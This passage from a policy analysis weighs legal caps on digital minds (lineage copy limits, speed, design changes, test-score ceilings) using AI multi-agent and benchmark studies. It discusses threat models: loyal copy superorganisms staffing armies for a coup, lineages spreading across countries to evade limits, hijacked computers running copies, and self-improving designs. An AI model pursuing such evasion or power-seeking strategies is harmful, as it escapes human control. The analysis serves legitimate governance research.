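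Copies who separated long ago are a problem for a lineage limit. After ten years they may have different jobs, friends and politics, yet one of them could be barred from making a copy because another, living in a different country, has used up the lineage's allowance. The law could let a copy found a new lineage after ten years apart, but these would have to be calendar years, because a copy running at 1,000 times human speed lives through ten subjective years in under four days.

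### Merged minds and identical runs

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe how two minds might merge through connections like those between the halves of one brain. Merging two emulated people, Albert and Bob, would mean adding links between their simulated neurons. The links could carry only an occasional exchange of information, or be so dense that each man has all the other's memories, so there is no obvious point at which two minds become one. Philosophical views differ on whether the result, "Albob", is both men or a new person who has replaced them.

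Sotala and Valpola also suggest that someone could copy themselves, merge with the copy and keep several streams of conscious thought going at once. If the law counted Albert and nine merged copies as one mind, he could avoid the limit this way. Counting streams of thought would prevent this, but an inspector might have to look inside the mind to find them. A simpler rule is that a merged mind uses as many places as the minds that went into it. Albob would then use one place from Albert's lineage and one from Bob's. Lawmakers would also need to decide who gets which allowance if Albob later splits into two people who both remember being Albert. Sotala and Valpola raise the same question about contracts that a merged mind signs before it splits.

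Two runs of the same program on the same inputs produce the same thoughts, so the second run protects against hardware failure but adds no ability. Bostrom and Shulman hold, however, that two runs contain twice as much conscious experience as one. A law meant to limit danger could therefore count them once, while a law meant to protect welfare should probably count them twice. Counting them twice is also safer for a cap, because the runs become two different workers as soon as their inputs differ.

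### Counting whoever controls the computers

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies, along with AIs from other companies, end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the law should count the assistant and its copies as one AI or eighteen. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with stable goals.

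Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It holds property, including computing power, and acts only through a secure digital certificate. AIs in charge of an A-corp would have reason to share control only with AIs who want the same things, since others might take the money. Arbel and colleagues expect this to sort AIs into units the law can recognise.

A copy limit could apply to each A-corp. Unlike a limit based on lineage or on individual persons, it would cover both copies and strangers who work together. But someone could set up ten A-corps, so the law would have to add together those with the same owner. The ownership rule also suits digital people poorly, since they presumably should not need a human owner to hold property. Shiller points out that counting basic computations avoids questions of identity, but a law that counted them would be a cap on computing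 power.

### Copies who act as one

The number of copies matters more if they all want the same thing. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copying could produce groups whose members would die for the group's aims. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same loyalties, which an employer can test at length before copying. Experience would gradually change those loyalties, so each copy would work for a short time before being deleted and replaced by a fresh one from the same file. Some people might agree to this because they see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, or because they care more about a cause than about their own survival.

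Shulman expects such groups, which he calls superorganisms, to outcompete emulations who want to live. Superorganisms could always work from their most productive state. They could also try different kinds of schooling on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. If competition pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would price everyone else out of the market.

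The political consequences are more alarming, because copies of one saved mind could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force, with perhaps one officer for every other resident. Shulman also imagines a war in which striking first destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see this as a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would see it as a temporary loss of members it could replace once it had built new hardware. Shulman thinks the copies' loyalty could also have good uses, such as enforcing treaties or a liberal constitution.

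Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that people who share values can still coordinate badly, and that keeping values the same across a large organisation takes a lot of resources. Firms and teams manage it better than nations. If every copy is short-lived and comes from one file, the group also innovates less, because there may be no way to combine what copies learn in different jobs. Property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains that Shulman describes. An emulation could agree before being copied that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate a bit better than strangers, but sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

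Hanson seems right about the economy, where organisations need people who adapt and disagree. His reply is less convincing for the army and police, since guards don't need to innovate and only have to stay loyal until they are next replaced. A coup also doesn't require a group that spans the world. A force of copies could be vulnerable if an enemy stole one, however. Bostrom and Shulman note that attackers could experiment on exact copies to find a psychological weakness, then use it against everyone copied from the same mind.

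### Each person or each lineage

If every copy counts as a new person with its own allowance, a cap on each person does nothing to limit superorganisms. A cap of ten members per lineage would limit them much more. A ruler who wanted a million identical soldiers would instead have to recruit from 100,000 lineages and test the loyalty of each separately. The same cap would hardly inconvenience a company, which could hire from 100,000 lineages just as companies hire strangers now. If Hanson is right that contracts can secure most of the cooperation needed, a lineage cap would leave most of the economic advantage of numbers in place.

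A lineage could exceed a national limit on copies by spreading across countries. If each of 190 countries allowed ten members, the lineage could have 1,900. Bostrom and Shulman observe that groups spread over several jurisdictions could survive action by any one state.

Punishment is also difficult, because someone who expects to be deleted by evening has little to fear from prison. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created its members. For a copy limit, this could mean taking fines from the lineage's shared funds or cutting its future allowance. But the surplus copies are people, so the state can't simply delete them. Bostrom and Shulman mention limiting the political power of copies who result from illegal mass replication, which would remove one motive for making them but would also penalise the copies for something their creator did.

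### How fast copies multiply

Shulman and Bostrom argue that copying could compress centuries of population growth into part of a human lifetime, because people can build hardware quickly as long as the minds running on it earn enough to pay for it. If each copy takes a month to earn the cost of another, one person becomes 4,096 in a year and almost 17 million in two. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 17 million people need about 17 million H100 chips. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, they need 170 billion, far more than anyone has made, so a shortage of hardware would stop the growth much earlier.

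Shulman and Bostrom worry that such growth would push wages below what biological humans need to live on, and that claims for public support would grow without end. A copy limit would slow the growth in claims, since each new person may need an income, but it would protect wages only if speed were limited too. One clerk at speed 1,000 can process as many forms as a thousand clerks at speed 1, but has only one vote and one claim to a basic income.

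### A thousand copies or a thousandfold speed

Suppose a project takes one person 100 days at speed 1. Ten days are waiting for the outside world, 20 are thinking that must happen in sequence, and 70 are thinking that several people can divide. Extending Amdahl's law to cover both copies and speed gives:

days = 10 + 20/s + 70/(N × s)

Here N is the number of copies and s is the speed of each copy. Every row below has a thinking rate of 1,000, so each needs about the same computing power.

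| Copies | Speed | Days | Times sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 30.1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 | 9.9 |

Adding copies shortens only the part of the work that can be divided among them, while higher speed shortens all the thinking. Ten copies at speed 1 would take 37 days, so raising a copy limit from ten to 1,000 would save this project only a week. The formula also overstates the benefit of copying, because it assumes that copies never misunderstand each other or do the same work twice.

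Copies do better than one fast person in several other situations. They can act in many places at once. A fast person with good connections can attend to many places in turn, but not to sites that are off the network or where someone can cut the link. Copies at those sites can work alone, and the others can continue if an enemy destroys some of them. Copies can also learn from many biological humans at once, who teach at their own pace. In one year, a thousand copies could each train with a different expert. Copies also suit scattered hardware. Someone who hijacks a thousand small computers may be able to run a separate copy on each, but slow links would prevent them from combining the machines into one very fast mind.

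### Experiments with teams of AI agents

The closest thing to a team of copies is a team of AI agents running the same language model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models, six sets of tasks and matched computing budgets. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. In planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. A single agent could look up a recipe, arrange the ingredients and craft the item, but teams split these steps into separate jobs and used their computing budget on messages. Across all the tests, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. They also tended to do worse on tasks where one agent already succeeded more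 than about 45% of the time, though the statistical model behind this threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in results.

Waiting for outside checks also reduces a team's advantage over a single agent. In *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026), a team of agents and a single agent repaired programs of different sizes. With four modules to fix, the team took 3.5 minutes and the single agent took 2.4. With 32 modules, the team was 3.69 times as fast as the single agent, but only 2.42 times as fast once the researchers added delays for outside checks.

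Extra agents can achieve more, as well as finish sooner, on long tasks whose results a computer can score. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 100 agents for 12 hours on each of 12 such tasks. The agents either worked alone or shared notes in teams of ten, and the researchers kept the best result. The best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks. In writing a formal mathematical proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0. In attacking a web browser, the closest of the 12 tasks to a dangerous capability, the teams' advantage was 16.7%.

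Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the expected best of N independent attempts:

best ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt and σ is how much scores vary. Working in a team raises μ. More attempts raise the second term, but slowly, since going from 10 to 100 attempts increases the square root by about 40%. One very large team makes a single attempt, so it gains nothing from the second term, and its average score can be lower than a smaller team's. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, teams of 100 agents scored lower than teams of 64, and ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

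They also found that a second agent helped more than extra time on one machine-learning task. Giving one agent 12 hours instead of six raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working together for six hours scored 5.4 points more than one. Doubling a person's speed is much like doubling their hours, so the 100-day example may overstate the benefit of speed when the person runs out of ideas. This result comes from a single task, though, and a human might get stuck less easily than the model did.

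Much larger teams can still help on a big enough job. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents spent six hours rebuilding complex programs from scratch without a coordinator. Across five programs, the share of tests the rebuilt versions passed rose from 19.31% with one agent to 20.68% with eight, 26.52% with 32 and 28.78% with 128. On pandoc, a document converter, it rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128, and another 896 agents added about four percentage points, bringing it to 55.06%. Total computing grew with the number of agents, so these results don't show that more copies are better than more speed.

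### When copies make the same mistakes

Adding copies helps less when the group has to judge something that nobody can check. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, asked copies of a small language model to bet on which of two answers was true. The copies tended to be wrong about the same questions. A standard formula turns the correlation between their errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent forecasters:

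effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

When the correlation between copies is 0.70, a group of ten or even a thousand is equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Groups of 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one copy. Mixing different models lowered the correlation to about 0.40, at which ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. But even very different minds fail at some of the same problems. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no vote among their answers could have been right on more than 94.8%.

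Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to training that steers models towards answers people prefer, which emulations would not go through. Copies of one person would start with the same brain and a lifetime of shared memories, and nobody knows how strongly their errors would correlate. The copies might differ more after working in different jobs. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, just giving the model copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

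A lineage limit, which caps the number of copies of one person, may achieve less than a drafter hopes. If the danger lies in good collective judgement, ten unrelated people may be more capable than a thousand copies of one person, because the copies share mistakes, and the limit would not restrict those ten people. Shared mistakes matter less when the group can divide the work or when a test shows which attempt succeeded, and both are often true of attacks on software.

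### What a copy limit prevents

A limit on each lineage is most useful against dangers that depend on one person having very many copies. Such a limit would make it hard to staff an army from one saved mind, win an election by copying voters, or act in thousands of disconnected places with the same purpose. It would also restrict repeated attempts at a problem, which can make up for limited individual ability. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, teams of a small model beat a much stronger one on four of eight tasks at the same cost.

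A limit on copies does little to restrict a single very capable mind. Without a limit on speed, a person legally allowed only one copy can finish the 100-day project in ten days, sooner than a thousand copies could. Anyone with spare computing power would then have a reason to use it for speed. A limit on copies also doesn't restrict what a single expert already knows or how well a redesigned mind can think.

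A digital person with no copies could also run a thousand ordinary AI agents like those in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. These agents don't have the standing of a person, so a copy limit wouldn't cover them, just as some computing caps don't cover work handed to other software.

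## Limiting changes to the design of a mind

Caps on computing power, speed and copies limit how much thinking a digital person can do, but not how good the thinking is. A memory cap prevents someone from greatly enlarging their mind, but not from arranging the same neurons better. So if a legislature fears a mind that thinks better than any human, and wants to limit what goes into that mind rather than how it scores on tests, it has to limit changes to the mind's design.

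There is no unit for measuring how much a mind has been redesigned, so apart from limits on size, a design limit has to be a rule about which changes are allowed.

### Five kinds of change

| Change | Likely effect on general ability | Use in treating illness or changing taste |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons or connections | Probably some increase | Replacing tissue lost to a stroke |
| Altered learning rules | Possibly a large increase | Treating memory loss |
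| New modules | Mostly limited to one field | Restoring sight |
| Direct links to tools or other minds | Depends on what is linked | Restoring speech |
| Changed motives | More work, but probably not better ideas | Treating addiction, or learning to like opera |

Sorting changes by kind doesn't separate medicine from enhancement. A learning rule that restores a patient's ability to form memories might let a healthy person learn faster than any human.

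New modules are the strangest of the five. Sotala takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, the idea of a "codic cortex", which would handle program code as the visual cortex handles sight. We see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light, and someone with a codic cortex might see just as directly that two differently written programs compute the same thing. This would mostly help with programming, but Sotala points out that a module specialised in creating modules would have a disproportionate effect.

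Direct links to other minds can range from quick messages to a full merger, which also affects the count of copies.

Changing a person's motives can make them more dangerous without making them cleverer, for example by removing a soldier's reluctance to kill. A rule that only restricts gains in ability would allow this, but a rule about motives would require inspectors to read mental content. People could also harm themselves by editing their own minds. In Sotala's example, an emulation distressed about friends dying gives itself the delusion that they are still alive, and afterwards may not want to undo it.

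Sotala suggests that people could find useful changes without understanding the brain well, by testing different changes on many copies and keeping the best. A limit on copies would therefore slow the search for better designs, even if the law didn't limit changes to the design itself.

### Where learning ends and redesign begins

A living brain rewires itself as it learns, and an emulation has to do the same. In some of the models that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, plasticity rules strengthen or weaken each synapse according to its history of spikes.

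One way to separate learning from redesign is to treat the mind as a program F that repeatedly updates a state:

next state = F(present state, input)

The state includes every value the program updates, such as voltages, synapse strengths and, in a detailed model, which neurons connect. F includes the plasticity rules. A person learns when F runs and changes the state, whereas replacing F redesigns them.

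This leaves a gap because an engineer can edit the state directly. If they copied a surgeon's synapses into someone else's motor cortex, F would stay the same, but the recipient would have learned nothing in the ordinary sense. To prevent this, the law would have to allow the state to change only by running F on ordinary input.

Programmers also choose what belongs to F and what belongs to the state. If the speed at which synapses change is a fixed number in the code, raising it is a redesign. But if the program stores that number separately for each synapse and adjusts it from hour to hour, as a model of the brain's chemistry might, raising it only changes the state. The same person could run on either version, so a company could turn a forbidden redesign into permitted learning by moving the number from the code to the data.

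### Four rules and one stroke patient

Suppose a woman has 16 billion neurons in her cortex, about the human average. A stroke destroys one billion of them, and she later becomes an emulation. Her doctors add 1.5 billion simulated neurons, a tenth of what she has left. She ends up with 16.5 billion, which is 3% more than before the stroke.

If the law freezes the program and lets the state change, whether the treatment is legal depends on how her software works. If the number of neurons is part of the data, the doctors can legally treat her without changing the program, but they could also legally add 100 billion neurons. If the law also forbids direct edits to the state, she can't even replace the billion she lost. Freezing the program is probably the easiest of the four rules to check, since trusted hardware can attest to which program it is running. But it also prevents people from fixing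 bugs or moving to more efficient code, unless the law exempts updates that leave the mind's behaviour unchanged, and it would be hard to prove that an update meets that condition.

Another rule would permit only changes that a human brain could undergo. If the rule applied to the process, it would forbid replacing a billion cortical neurons lost to a stroke, because an adult brain doesn't regrow them. The treatment would be allowed if the rule applied only to the result, since many healthy people have 16.5 billion cortical neurons. But a rule about results would also let someone of average ability become as able as the most gifted human who could ever live.

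The changes a human brain could undergo also depend on what medicine can do. Sotala notes that emulations could imitate the effects of drugs, surgery and genetic engineering. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* cites an experiment by Xing and colleagues, who gave mice a gene that only humans have. The mice grew a larger neocortex with more neurons in its upper layers, and their cognitive abilities increased. If the law counts genetic engineering before birth among the changes a human brain "could undergo", it permits a great deal.

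The effect of a limit on size is the clearest. If the limit is her size before the stroke, she can have only one billion of the 1.5 billion new neurons. If it is 20 billion neurons for everyone, she can have them all. An inspector could estimate the size of her mind from the memory it uses, but the limit would not restrict changes to its learning rules or a better arrangement of the same neurons.

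With a list of approved changes, the regulator could consider the reason for a change. It might approve replacing lost cortex up to 105% of the original amount, because new tissue may work less well than old. The woman would then get her treatment, but a healthy person who wanted the same neurons would not get them. But someone has to assess every entry on the list, so people with rare illnesses might wait years. Two changes that are safe separately could also be dangerous together. And a list gives the regulator a say over what kinds of mind may exist, which some people will find more worrying than enhancement.

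### Brain size and test scores

A size limit alone may not be enough, because brain size predicts ability only weakly in humans. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people in total. They found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Earlier meta-analyses got 0.33, 0.24 and 0.31, depending partly on which studies they included and how they corrected for measurement problems. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore ran the analysis in many defensible ways. Most gave correlations in the mid-0.20s, and the extremes were 0.10 and 0.37. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a similar figure, 0.276, from a single sample of 18,426 people in the UK.

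The standard deviation is roughly 10% of the average for adult brain volume and 15 points for IQ. A correlation of 0.24 therefore predicts that someone with a 10% larger brain will score about 3.6 points higher (0.24 × 15), or between 1.5 and 5.6 points at the extremes. If the same relationship held for added neurons, the stroke patient's extra 3% would add about one point.

The relationship between brain size and intelligence might not hold for her. Part of it seems to be causal, since *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* finds that gene variants for a larger head in infancy are associated with higher intelligence test scores. But those people grew up with their larger brains, while she would get new neurons as an adult, and their value would depend on how well the engineers connected them. Size also isn't decisive. Men have substantially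 larger brains than women on average, but the difference in mean intelligence is very small or absent, probably because other features of the brain compensate.

Comparisons between species cover a wider range of brain sizes, but mass is a poor guide to cognitive ability. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) dissolved half of a whale's brain into a suspension and counted the cell nuclei. The whole brain weighed 2.7 kilograms, about twice as much as a human's, but its cortex had only 3.2 billion neurons, a fifth of the human number. An earlier method had put the whale's count at 12.8 billion. The new count is similar to those of baboons and macaws, and supports the team's view that the number of cortical neurons predicts cognitive ability far better than brain mass does. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons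 as gorillas and orangutans.

Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, are more sceptical. They had cited the old whale counts as evidence that neuron numbers don't determine cognition. They withdrew that argument after the new count, but they still consider neuron numbers a noisy predictor. If extra neurons reliably improved thinking, the effect should also appear within a species. It does in guppies bred for different brain sizes, but a study of laboratory mice didn't find it, and the evidence in humans is mixed.

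Arrangement matters too. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that crows and parrots, with brains of 1 to 25 grams, have cognitive abilities similar to those of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. The large number of neurons in the relevant areas of birds' brains explains some of this, but the forebrains of birds and mammals are also built quite differently.

So a size limit doesn't need to be tight within the human range, where a brain 10% larger predicts an IQ only a few points higher. Nobody knows what a human brain with ten times as many neurons could do, and I expect neither the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans nor the animal comparisons to be a reliable guide.

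### Gains in AI without a new base model

AI developers can improve a finished model without building a new one. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same gains. For example, researchers taught a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and teaching them to the model typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. The gains were often confined to one kind of task, and the team had low confidence in each estimate.

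That survey predates reasoning models, which have gained much more from further training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from training it further. Such training mostly changes a model's learned weights, not its architecture. A law that limited changes to a mind's design, but counted those weights as something the mind had learned, would have allowed all of that progress.

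Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation per answer. For a digital person, more computation per answer means more time to think, which a design limit doesn't restrict but a computing cap does.

The software around a model can also greatly affect its performance. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol played unfamiliar puzzle games. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar jump for a later model, from 62.7% to 98.6%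 at the same effort setting. These results are better evidence that forgetting harms performance than that extra equipment improves it, and an emulation would normally keep its memories anyway.

On programming tasks, the surrounding software has become less important as models have improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of one set of problems, depending on the software. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran each of three models with three sets of software. The choice of software explained only 0.3% of the variation in which tasks they solved, while the choice of model explained 2.7%. In *HarnessX* (2026), an AI system rewrote the software around other models and raised their success rates by 14.5 points on average, with the largest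 gains for weak models. If people are similar, outside tools would do more to narrow the gap between ordinary and gifted minds than to extend the abilities of the most gifted.

### The whitelist in a draft treaty

The 2025 treaty draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a written design limit. It would let developers use only approved techniques in any training run above 10²² FLOP. An international technical body would keep the list of approved techniques and could exempt safe uses, such as medical technology. Before a run above the threshold could start, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to check the code against the list and approve the run in writing.

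The draft has a separate limit for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's ceiling for new ones, and had published many of them. Scher and colleagues don't think anyone could stop people from using these models, but they think governments could prevent large modifications. The draft therefore bans further training above 10²³ FLOP. That would still allow many improvements that need little compute, since the limit is 1% of the compute used to train a 10²⁵ FLOP model. The research restrictions also don't cover methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompts.

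A legislature couldn't simply copy these rules for digital people. The draft defines training as any computation that optimises a system's parameters through learning, which might include an emulation's everyday experience. At speed 1, a person running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would reach 10²³ FLOP after about three years of life, and one running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would reach it in under three hours. The law would have to exempt ordinary learning, which would require the same difficult distinction between learning and redesign.

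The treaty is also based on the assumption that small modifications are fairly safe. That may not be true of brains, since adding one connection was enough to complete the escape circuit in the fly model. A list for digital people should probably cover small edits as well as large ones, which would give the regulator far more to assess.

### How closely design tracks danger

A limit on design changes does not reduce the danger from an unaltered gifted mind. For any given talent, about 8,000 people now alive are one in a million. A company that wants an exceptional weapons designer could scan one of them, with or without consent, and run many copies at high speed. None of this changes the mind's design, so only the other caps would restrict it.

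Tools outside the mind can often do the same work as an implant, just as a calculator can do arithmetic. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended with programs for combat and moving guards. A ban on implants would matter more where the implant changes what a person notices. Someone with a codic cortex might spot a flaw in a program that they would never have thought to check with a tool.

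A strict limit would restrain many people who want harmless changes, such as treating an illness or changing a taste. Freezing everyone's design could leave someone with depression or dementia untreated, even though engineers might know exactly which values to change. The case for a limit is much stronger for changes that take a mind beyond the human range, especially new learning rules or modules that design further modules. Humans have improved their technology and institutions for thousands of years with much the same brain. A digital person who could improve their own design might use each improvement to find the next, and caps on speed and the number of copies would only slow this down.

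Artificial people built from scratch need a different rule, because they have no original brain to compare with. If the law restricts only changes, a developer can give a new mind any design and register that design as the starting point. The law would also have to regulate how developers make these minds, as the treaty's whitelist does for AI models.

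## Limiting scores on tests of ability

A ceiling on test scores seems the most direct cap because it limits what a digital person can do, whether the ability comes from a new module, a larger memory or a better education. Unlike a cap on computing, it wouldn't loosen as software improved. Kaplan describes how a fixed amount of computing now produces much more capability in AI models than it used to. A legislature that fears people who can break into power grids could forbid anyone from scoring above a certain level on a test of that skill.

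A test score depends on ability, but also on the questions, the time allowed, the tools available and how hard the person tries. The law has to specify the questions, time and tools, but effort is mostly up to the person taking the test.

### What the test should measure

A cap on general ability would restrict every gifted person, including those whose talents are harmless, such as poets. A cap on specific dangerous skills, such as designing pathogens or attacking computer networks, would target dangerous abilities more closely and leave most people unrestricted. But those skills are often useful for defence as well, since some people look for software flaws in order to repair them. A list of skills would also cover only the dangers that someone foresaw when writing it.

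The drafter also has to decide whether to test the person alone or with tools. Testing without tools understates what someone could do in practice, but testing with them may mostly measure the tools, and good enough tools could put people of ordinary ability over the limit. One compromise is to give a biological human the same tools and count only how much better the digital person does, but this would let through anyone whose tools are dangerous no matter who uses them.

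Combining several skills into one score can hide the one that matters. Suppose a law caps the average of ten skills at 70 out of 100. Someone who scores 100 at attacking networks and 60 at everything else averages 64 and is within the cap. A separate limit for each skill would catch them, but each added test is another chance for error. If a law uses 20 tests, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly putting a person over its limit, about 18% of people who are actually under every limit will fail at least one test.

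The test also needs a rule for whether to set time limits in subjective time or clock time. A three-hour exam gives a person running at 1,000 times human speed about four months to think. Subjective time makes the test a fairer measure of ability, but clock time is more relevant if the worry is an attack that moves too fast for its victims to respond.

### Putting different tests on one scale

A regulator who wants a single ceiling on general ability has to compare people who took different tests. Psychologists do this with item response theory, which *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) adapts from educational testing to AI. The theory estimates a person's chance of answering a question correctly from their ability and the question's properties. Leaving out lucky guesses, the formula is:

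chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number a, called discrimination, sets how sharply the question separates people of different ability. Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, while someone one unit more able has a 73% chance if a is 1 and a 95% chance if a is 3. Testers don't know these values beforehand, so they estimate them together from everyone's answers.

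*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same curve to a model's average score on a whole benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), because results for individual questions are often unavailable. It fits the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

Here is a small invented example with a set to 1 for both tests:

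| Person | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 73% | Not taken |
| Ben | 88% | 27% |
| Cleo | Not taken | 50% |

A score of 73% puts Ada one unit above the easy test's difficulty. Ben's 88% on the easy test puts him two units above its difficulty, and his 27% on the hard test puts him one unit below that test's difficulty, so the hard test is three units harder than the easy one. Cleo's 50% puts her level with the hard test, so she is two units more able than Ada, although they have no test in common.

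Ho and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. A single number worked fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

The combined benchmark score has problems as a legal limit. Its zero point is arbitrarily set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Its estimates can shift whenever someone adds results, so a person could cross the limit because other people took a test. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, so a regulator could push someone over the limit by reorganising the tests.

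Specialists are a more serious problem, because a ceiling on the index would allow a digital person of modest general ability who is exceptional at one dangerous thing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Humans spend decades specialising, so the gaps between a digital person's skills could easily be larger than those between these models' skills.

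### How long a task someone can finish

A time horizon expresses ability in more familiar units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a human a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. The team at METR timed skilled humans on the tasks, had AI agents attempt the same ones, and fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to how long a task takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts a 50% success rate.

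In a simple case, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the time a human needs and h is the horizon. Suppose a digital person succeeds at 80% of the 15-minute tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks. Both results fit a horizon of 60 minutes, since 1/(1 + 15/60) is 80% and 1/(1 + 240/60) is 20%. If the law required 80% reliability instead, the same person's horizon would be only 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so a statute would have to say which it means.

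In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A legislature might find a limit of, say, one week easier to discuss than a limit of 3.1 index units. But ordinary engineers finish projects that take months, so an emulation of one would probably exceed a one-week limit from the start.

The unit also depends on which humans the tester times. When METR's contractors fixed problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a maintainer two hours could therefore count as 10 to 36 hours if the tester times a contractor instead. Skilled humans also fail often. In one set of 558 timed attempts, 286 succeeded, which makes it hard to say what horizon an ordinary expert has.

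A limit on the horizon wouldn't restrict how fast a digital person works, because the horizon depends on how long tasks take humans, not how long they take the digital person. One who finishes a day's work in 90 seconds can have the same horizon as one who needs the whole day.

### Tests that became too easy

Many tests of AI have become too easy within a year or two. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on that set of puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same puzzles in November 2026. When ARC Prize launched the next set, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, humans could solve all of its games and the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. METR's 2025 tasks would take a person up to about 30 hours, and AI agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so those tasks are becoming too easy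 as well.

Near the top of a test, small differences in score correspond to large differences in ability. With discrimination set to 1, raising a score from 95% to 99% takes a gain of 1.65 units on the ability scale used by Ho and colleagues, or three years of progress at the rate they measured. A few wrong answers in the marking key could hide a gain of that size.

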